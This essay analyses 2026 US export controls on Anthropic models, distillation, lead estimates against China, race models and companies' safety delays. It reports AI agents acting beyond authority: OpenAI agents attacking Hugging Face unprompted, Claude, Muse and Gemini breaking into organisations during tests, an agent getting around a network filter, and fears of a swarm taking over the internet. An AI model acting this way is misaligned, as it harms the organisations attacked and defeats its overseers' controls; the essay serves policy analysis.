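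A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. The table shows three ways to apply that rule to a model, based on Rozenshtein and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review.

| What the government would be controlling | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
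| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive those outputs | Lutnick's letter covered whole models and listed no outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

Only the last reading supports an order as broad as Lutnick's, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might defend it by pointing to distillation. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, giving the rival access comes close to handing over the technology. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code in a similar case. Object code is the version of a program that computers run and people can barely read, and the rule exempts it even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code that programmers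 wrote.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may decide there is nothing left to rule on.

### A security order and a safety delay

The administration has resisted calls to slow AI development, yet in June it took the most capable public American model off the market for 18 days. Its stated reasons overlap with the usual ones for a safety delay. Officials thought a safeguard had failed, that the failure could help attackers, and that the model should stay offline until Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although he has often accused it of fear-mongering about AI risk.

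Lutnick was concerned about foreign military intelligence, so he could let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 while the public version stayed off. A company might instead delay a model because it might act outside its instructions or because its safeguards do not work, and these concerns apply to a user in Ohio as much as to one in Shanghai. Restricting access by nationality would do nothing to stop a model from acting outside its instructions, and would only partly address the risk from failed safeguards.

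In June officials cited China as a reason to make Americans wait, although opponents of safety delays usually argue that America cannot wait because China will catch up. The officials also seem to have seen no conflict between the stoppage and American leadership. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post saying that two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 had strengthened America's lead in AI. Anyone who accepts that claim can hardly argue that a two-week safety delay is long enough in itself to hand China the lead.

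The case provides much less evidence about longer delays or pacing. Lutnick's order covered two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a six-month gap. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have reduced confidence in the American AI industry.

Politics may also have played a part in the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, while Sacks denied any connection. If officials acted partly to punish Anthropic, the order is weak evidence of how they weigh caution against speed. But *US lifts restrictions on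 Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which a grudge against Anthropic cannot explain.

### Distillation as a second reason to restrict access

Lutnick's order concerned what foreigners might do with a model. American developers also restrict access to keep competitors from learning from their models. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage through use that looks ordinary.

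Anthropic published disclosures about distillation in February and September 2026. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a statement on distillation, which turned a complaint about broken terms of service into a national-security matter. Beijing denies the American accusations. Moonshot says design changes explain Kimi K3's progress, but a developer can improve its design and also train on a competitor's answers. Both the American and Chinese companies have a commercial interest in being believed, and outsiders have trouble checking their claims because the American company holds the records of who used its model and the Chinese company knows what went into its training data.

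Companies began restricting customers well before the government did. American developers already refused users in China when Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. A ban based on location blocks a company's office in Shanghai but not its subsidiary in Singapore. A ban based on ownership also blocks the subsidiary, though an independent reseller can still pass on its access. Lutnick's nationality test would have excluded a Chinese engineer at a Boston hospital while allowing an American to buy access for a Chinese laboratory. Ownership is the most relevant of the three tests for distillation, but none works unless the developer can identify its customers.

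The evidence that newer defences work is thin. An anonymous source partly blamed them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If the source is right, Z.ai had been relying on outputs from American models, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's denial. But Z.ai is also short of chips, and one anonymous account is not enough to separate the two causes. Even effective defences would not remove what developers have already learned from earlier models.

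Distillation also matters for safety. A developer can use it to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if that developer then publishes the weights, neither company can withdraw the copy. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to control access even if it has no interest in beating China. A developer that simply wants fewer competitors can also cite this risk to justify the same policy.

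### What access controls cost, and the case for them

Foreign governments and companies lost a tool that some had been using to defend their networks. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

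These reactions matter to an administration that wants the world to depend on American technology. Customers who have seen a model disappear in one evening have a reason to want one they can run on their own machines, and many of the best such models are Chinese. It is unclear how many customers Anthropic lost, but its other models stayed available throughout, which probably limited the damage. Spencer Fane still advises companies to address government shutdowns of models in their contracts and to make sure their suppliers can switch to another model.

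The order also affected Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign-born and use its latest models in their work. Rozenshtein warns that restricting foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and over time could make it harder for American laboratories to hire the talent that keeps them ahead. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised the concern that laboratories might become less open with the government about their models. A company that reports a weakness in its safeguards may now fear losing the product.

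Supporters of access controls can answer that a model with exceptional hacking ability is dangerous in the wrong hands and that officials may have only hours to act. The law firm Mayer Brown, which wrote the Mondaq analysis, criticises the order's scope but accepts that publicly known facts support concern about foreign military intelligence. A company can also withdraw a closed model and later restore it, as Anthropic did, so a mistaken order does less harm than a mistaken release of open weights.

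A narrower order, limited to China and Russia, would have spared most of the allies and employees. Many Chinese researchers already reach American models through proxies in other countries, so they could have easily evaded such an order. But if Anthropic had tried to serve only Americans under the worldwide order, they could have evaded that too by posing as Americans. Checking customers' identities and limiting the most dangerous functions to approved users would address the problem more directly. Commerce's partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June was close to that approach.

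Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's complaint about June was that officials had followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that complaint, but four House members from both parties, with no stake in the product, asked similar questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and whether it planned a general rule.

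### No general rule so far

BIS appears to have issued no general rule on foreign access to models since June. The only written control on exporting models was in the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations in training, which BIS believed no existing model had reached. The control exempted published weights and did not cover ordinary use of a model over the internet. The November 2026 rule on rented chips deleted it, according to Holland & Knight.

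The November rule may still help BIS claim authority over models, because it restricts renting out computing power, a service that BIS used to treat as outside export controls, as WilmerHale notes. The comparison is imperfect because the rule applies to chips physically shipped abroad, whereas Fable 5's weights can stay on a server in the United States while foreigners use the model.

For now the government relies on the voluntary arrangement in Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can show officials a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. This makes the arrangement less voluntary than it looks. He expected more rules on frontier releases. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish which technical features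 of models concern it, so developers would know before launch whether their model might need a licence.

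## How much delay a lead allows

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they led China. If they slowed by more, he wrote in a passage that Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He concluded that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible, because a larger lead would let them slow down more.

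Amodei wanted to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought it could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

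Pacing, as he uses the term, lets training continue but gives companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to check it. To protect the lead, he wants to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guard models better against theft and stop unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He held the same position in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a full pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

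The argument depends on five premises:

1. Developers can turn extra months into safer models.
2. Chinese developers will keep moving at the same speed whatever American ones do.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the risks that a longer slowdown would reduce.
4. Somebody can measure the lead well enough to know when it is nearly gone.
5. The steps that widen the lead do not themselves make AI more dangerous.

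The premise about Chinese speed matters most for the arithmetic, because it makes a seven-month lead worth exactly seven months of delay. Amodei may mean it as a cautious assumption, since his campaign against distillation suggests he thinks Chinese progress depends partly on American models. According to *America First*, an essay in a Substack newsletter, people who warn that China would overtake a slower America often also say that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If they are right about the copying, slower American progress would slow China too, perhaps without any treaty. The essay says that this is speculation and that somebody should measure how much each foreign model depends on American ones.

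The claim that falling behind is dangerous also needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America must lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would give a country military dominance, since factories, energy and alliances also matter.

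### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to answer the question about Chinese speed by estimating how large the gap would be if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. It starts from a gap of about seven months, the average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. It compares following to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying in the leader's slipstream. A developer can follow by distilling another developer's models, waiting until training data and practice environments become cheaper, copying proven methods, or stealing secrets.

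ChinaTalk reports the main estimate, which comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). Leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

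A simplified version of the first calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that the leader's effective compute, which counts both more chips and better training methods, grows by a factor of g each year. If a rival always has 1/R as much, it reaches the leader's present level after a lag of

lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln g

With R at 16, a lag of 13 months requires g to be about 13. The lag would be 19 months if g were 6 and 10 months if g were 30.

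Nobody knows g precisely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different assumptions could change some estimates of the contribution from better methods by close to a factor of ten. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute would be at most eight months behind without copying anything, so distillation would hardly be needed to explain why the gap is small. One commenter objected that the estimate rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection suggests that 60 is too high, but it doesn't establish that 13 is right.

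The compute ratio matters less because the formula uses its logarithm. Lowering the ratio from 16 to 11, the figure Anthropic cites, shortens the lag from 13 months to about 11. If Washington stopped all overseas renting and the ratio rose to 21, the American lead would grow by little more than a month, to about 14 months. On the same reasoning, ending distillation would add more than six months.

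The evidence for the distillation estimate is weaker. ChinaTalk calls it useful but scarce, and cites DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers. DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning and was teaching models much weaker than R1. A Chinese company copying Claude sees less of Claude's reasoning and is trying to improve a model already close to the frontier, so it may gain less from each answer, though it may also collect far more answers.

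Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured. The match only weakly supports the two estimates, because other pairs would fit as well, such as 10 months for compute and 3 for distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of following together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that counting unreleased models would add about two months to the American lead. Its headline estimate, that China would be 13 to 14 months behind on its own, leaves out those two months.

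ChinaTalk is unconvinced by the objection that Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips with cleverer methods. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason why labs with less compute would find such methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Chinese inventions also spread to American labs.

Chinese dependence may already be falling. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that new defences, including hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are assessing their own defences, and neither figure measures how much worse a rival's next model will be. Copiers may also not need the hidden reasoning, since researchers have trained models to reconstruct a plausible version from a question, an answer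 and a short summary.

Hiding a model's reasoning does least to stop competitors from copying its coding ability. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's own computer, the customer can record each action, and a competitor can use the tests to check which actions worked. Coding is also the ability a model most needs to help build its successor or attack other systems, so copying may be hardest to stop in the area that worries Amodei most.

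### A six-month delay, worked through

The following example is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that American developers are seven months ahead and there is a six-month delay. One month here means the amount of progress American developers made in a month before the delay. During the delay they move at a fraction p of their old speed, and Chinese developers, who get no new American releases, move at speed r. The new gap is

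7 + 6(p − r)

If American progress stops, p is 0 and the gap becomes 7 − 6r. If American labs keep developing at full speed but delay releasing their models, p is 1 and the true gap becomes 7 + 6(1 − r).

| Chinese speed without new American releases | American progress stops | American progress at half speed | American labs only release later |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (no slowdown) | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
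| r = 0.75 | 2.5 months | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| r = 0.5 | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Amodei's limit corresponds to the first row and a complete stop, which would still leave America a month ahead. But if the starting gap were four months, the smallest Epoch has measured, the same stop would leave China two months ahead.

No one has measured r, but ChinaTalk's figures give a rough estimate. If Chinese developers would be about 13.5 months behind on their own, they would need about that long to reach the level at which American developers stopped. They start seven months behind, so they would make seven months of progress in that time, which puts r, their average speed, at about 0.5. The true value could be higher, because they would keep what they have already learned from American models, or lower, because they would no longer benefit from new American research.

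An estimate of the available delay cannot count the effect of blocking copying twice, as extra lead and as a slowdown in China. If American companies blocked all copying and the lead grew to 13.5 months, Chinese developers would already be working independently, so r would be 1 and a full stop would use up the lead in 13.5 months. If the companies did nothing about copying, the lead would be 7 months and r about 0.5, and a full stop would use up the lead in about the same time. Blocking copying would still give America 6.5 months more lead while its developers keep working.

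In practice r would not change on the first day of a delay, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale. If they moved at full speed for three months and at half speed for three more, they would make 4.5 months of progress. The gap would then be 2.5 months after a full stop, or 8.5 months if American labs had only delayed their releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an idea of how long such learning can last. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several labs likewise followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with their own. Epoch suggests that just knowing something is possible can persuade other labs to work on it.

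The example also leaves out theft, which would become more tempting if American companies kept their best models secret for longer. And it holds Chinese compute constant, although a delay could coincide with tighter chip controls or the arrival of better Chinese chips.

A slowdown that limits compute may reduce the lead by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its lead. In the simplified formula above, halving American compute shortens the lag from 13 months to about 10. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on compute or on automated research to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

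Delaying only the releases appears to use up almost none of the lead in the table, but it does the least to reduce the dangers Amodei describes, because the company can still use its models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them. A release delay mainly helps prevent misuse by customers and copying by competitors.

Outside observers would also find it hard to tell how much of the lead was left. Suppose American progress stops and r is 1. After six months, the best Chinese model matches an American model released seven months earlier, so a method that counts calendar months would still show a seven-month gap. But only one month of progress would then separate the two countries, and the measured gap would drop to zero a month later. The public figures would look the same if American labs were still developing models in secret.

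The forward-looking gap, scaling01's term for the time Chinese developers would need to reach today's American level, is therefore more useful for planning a delay than the usual measure.

### Why a close race can make developers careless

Amodei's case for a large lead resembles a result in game theory. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model as a game the teams play once. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

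A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To prevent that, the leader chooses

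s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

So a leader with a larger Δ can be more careful, as Amodei argues. But under the formula, the leader could be just as careful with half the lead if the rivals cared half as much about who won.

More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The risk rises because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up, so the leader has to take more risk to stay in front. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether taking more risk would change who wins.

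This happens because close races are common in the example. When the lead is greater than 0.5, knowing about it makes the leader safer. If countries behaved like these teams, a ranking that showed America and China nearly level would make the leader less careful, and one that showed a wide gap would make it more careful.

Countries differ from the teams in the model in ways that affect the result. The model has one race with one winner, whereas a country that falls behind in AI can continue and may catch up. The model also fixes each team's capability in advance, which rules out the effect ChinaTalk expects, that a leader slowing down would slow its rival too. Each team in the model chooses its own level of safety, whereas Washington mostly leaves that choice to several companies that are competing with one another.

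The model also holds enmity fixed, although governments can raise or lower it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In the model, such officials would have an e close to 1.

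The finding about knowledge may reverse when rivals meet repeatedly and can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The model seems closer to the position of two governments trying to keep an agreement, since neither would want to wait while the other might be racing in secret.

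Two other models reach opposite conclusions about whether countries would ever hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and both race however large the catastrophe might be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Uncertainty about who would win makes a moratorium more attractive, because neither side can count on winning. If countries knew exactly what it took to build superintelligence, a leader might race because it expected to win. That possibility is a problem for Amodei's hope that a leader will use a large advantage to slow down.

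### How large a lead is enough

Qian mainly objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. She infers from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A condition without a number can never be met, because somebody can ask for a wider gap whenever it grows. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One way to get ahead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

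The necessary lead depends on the length of the delay, so people can work it out once somebody proposes one. America already leads by enough for the proposals Amodei made in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Even if American progress stopped and China's did not slow, a 90-day delay would use three months of a seven-month lead, and a six-week delay would use one and a half. The lost time would add up if every new model brought another wait, but other research could continue in the meantime.

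Some safety rules would use so little of the lead that its size has little bearing on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and describes them as relatively cheap.

America would find it much harder to keep its lead while taking the extra year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. It could stop for 12 months and stay ahead only if Chinese developers moved at less than 58% of the earlier American speed, and for 24 months only if they moved at less than 29%. If they moved at half that speed, a one-year stop would leave America one month ahead, and a two-year stop would leave China five months ahead. Amodei proposes slowing progress rather than stopping it, which would use up less of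 the lead each month but take longer to gain the same amount of time.

Anthropic has come closest to naming a sufficient lead. Its paper on 2028 describes a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the same as the extra time Amodei wants, but presents it as the result of good policy, not as the point at which American companies would begin to slow down. Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has not said that he is waiting for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Qian's objection still applies to the longer slowdown.

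A policymaker could meet the objection by setting in advance how long the delay would last, how small a lead would end it, and who would measure the lead. Measuring it would be difficult. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The safest rule would leave a margin of several months and use evaluators who can see unreleased American models, since public rankings could not show whether progress had slowed.

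Governments can prepare for a slowdown before they agree on any of these numbers. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend that the United States start with measures it would not regret if the risks turned out smaller than feared. They cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to support work on technical and governance tools for pacing. Developing those tools would not require American companies to give up any of their lead, so the work does not have to wait until the lead is wider.

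## Safety delays companies took in 2026, and the part foreign rivals played

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for holding back a dangerous model, and both companies' rules allow them to relax those limits if competitors are less careful. The passages on competitors do not mention China. When American companies delayed models in 2026, they were mostly reacting to what their own systems had done, since several had broken into other organisations' computers.

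### How competition weakens a promise to wait

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety promise. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* called it a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it fell short.

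*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that its promise was unconditional.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. The company admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

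Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to what it calls highly capable models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

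Suppose Anthropic finished a highly capable model in March, OpenAI was going to finish one in May with weak safeguards, and the best Chinese developer needed until October. The 2025 policy would have kept Anthropic waiting until its own safeguards were adequate. Neither promise in the 2026 policy would apply, because OpenAI would be too close behind to trigger the first and its safeguards would be too weak to trigger the second. The Chinese developer would not change this result. If OpenAI had strong safeguards, however, a Chinese developer with weak ones that was not far behind could release Anthropic from its promise to match OpenAI's.

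Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is still significant, and it doesn't say how many months would count. Qian found the same gap in the national debate. The first promise also requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, so it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay when the evidence is unclear. The company has set itself one check, which applies if it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the risk report, which must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

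The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. It still contains both promises and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but neither addition requires it to.

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025 and is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for the most severe risks. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

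The framework still applies, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, calls it "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. But Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may change. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far, and outsiders would probably know if it had, because the company promised to announce any adjustment.

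Neither company says whether it means foreign or domestic competitors. For Anthropic, "competitor" mostly means American companies, because they are its closest rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* names OpenAI, xAI and Google as the rivals putting pressure on the company in February. Anthropic's policy mentions states mainly as attackers that might steal a model's weights.

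China could matter more under OpenAI's clause, which depends on what a rival has released, not on how close the rival is to the lead. A Chinese open-weight model six months behind could still count under the clause if it were dangerous enough, because users can remove its safeguards.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI acted first, in response to the July attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI had been testing. On 7 August it paused internal work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

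Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted hacking evaluations run by outside testers and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company had announced a month before the post that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, and staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

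Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company during a test after a configuration error gave it internet access. That incident may have contributed to the delay.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, reported that the company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI disclosed the incidents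 at about the same time.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU adds that the company's researchers had raised concerns.

Anthropic announced the next delays on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained model to work on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says Amodei called the training delay proactive and not a response to any security or safety risk.

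| Company and date | Trigger | What it held back | Length | China in the reported reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Outside hacking evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | No |
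| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, September | Agent got past a network filter; probes of government websites | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, September | Model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No |
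| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of the next generation | At least six weeks | Only as a reason not to stop altogether |
| Anthropic, November | Safety work needed to keep up | General release of new advanced models | Unclear | Only as a reason not to stop altogether |

OpenAI's August pause ended within the month. It is unclear whether its September pause has ended or whether GPT-6.1 Astra will ever come out. Anthropic's training delay runs into January 2027, and Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the company may extend it.

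The companies chose these delays themselves, whereas the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June. The companies could also decide when to end the delays. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough.

Companies continued much of their work during most of the delays. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research while its big training run waits, according to Exame. That research can improve the run once it starts, so the company probably loses less than six weeks of progress. OpenAI's September pause was the broadest because it also covered use of the strongest models with tools. Models need tools for much of their useful work inside a company, but can also use them to break into other people's systems.

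An incident did not always lead to a delay. Google disclosed on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May (KTVU lists the case among the year's incidents). Google does not appear to have announced a pause in response. Anthropic's November decision to delay followed months of incidents across the industry, but no particular incident prompted it.

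### Whose lead a delay uses up

When one company waits, it loses ground mainly to other American companies. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are level and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If OpenAI stops for six weeks while Anthropic continues, OpenAI falls six weeks behind Anthropic, but the United States is still seven months ahead because Anthropic is. If both stop for six weeks and Chinese developers do not slow down, neither company gains on the other and the American lead shrinks to about five and a half months.

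The fear of losing to China is therefore a weak objection to most of the delays in the table, but a more serious one to an agreement or law that slows every American company. A delay by a company well ahead of its domestic competitors is an exception, because it would also reduce the country's lead. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September commentary, that only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. If that is right, a delay by either company would reduce the national lead only slightly as long as the other keeps going.

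Anthropic's 14-day wait suggests how long a company will delay when its rivals don't have to. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 days, more than four times as long. One explanation for the difference is that a law would delay OpenAI and Google too, but Anthropic also describes the 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen them.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. He also thinks AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much his objection depends on China. If Amodei would still say no, his other two reasons are enough for him, and a treaty with Beijing would not change his mind about a full pause.

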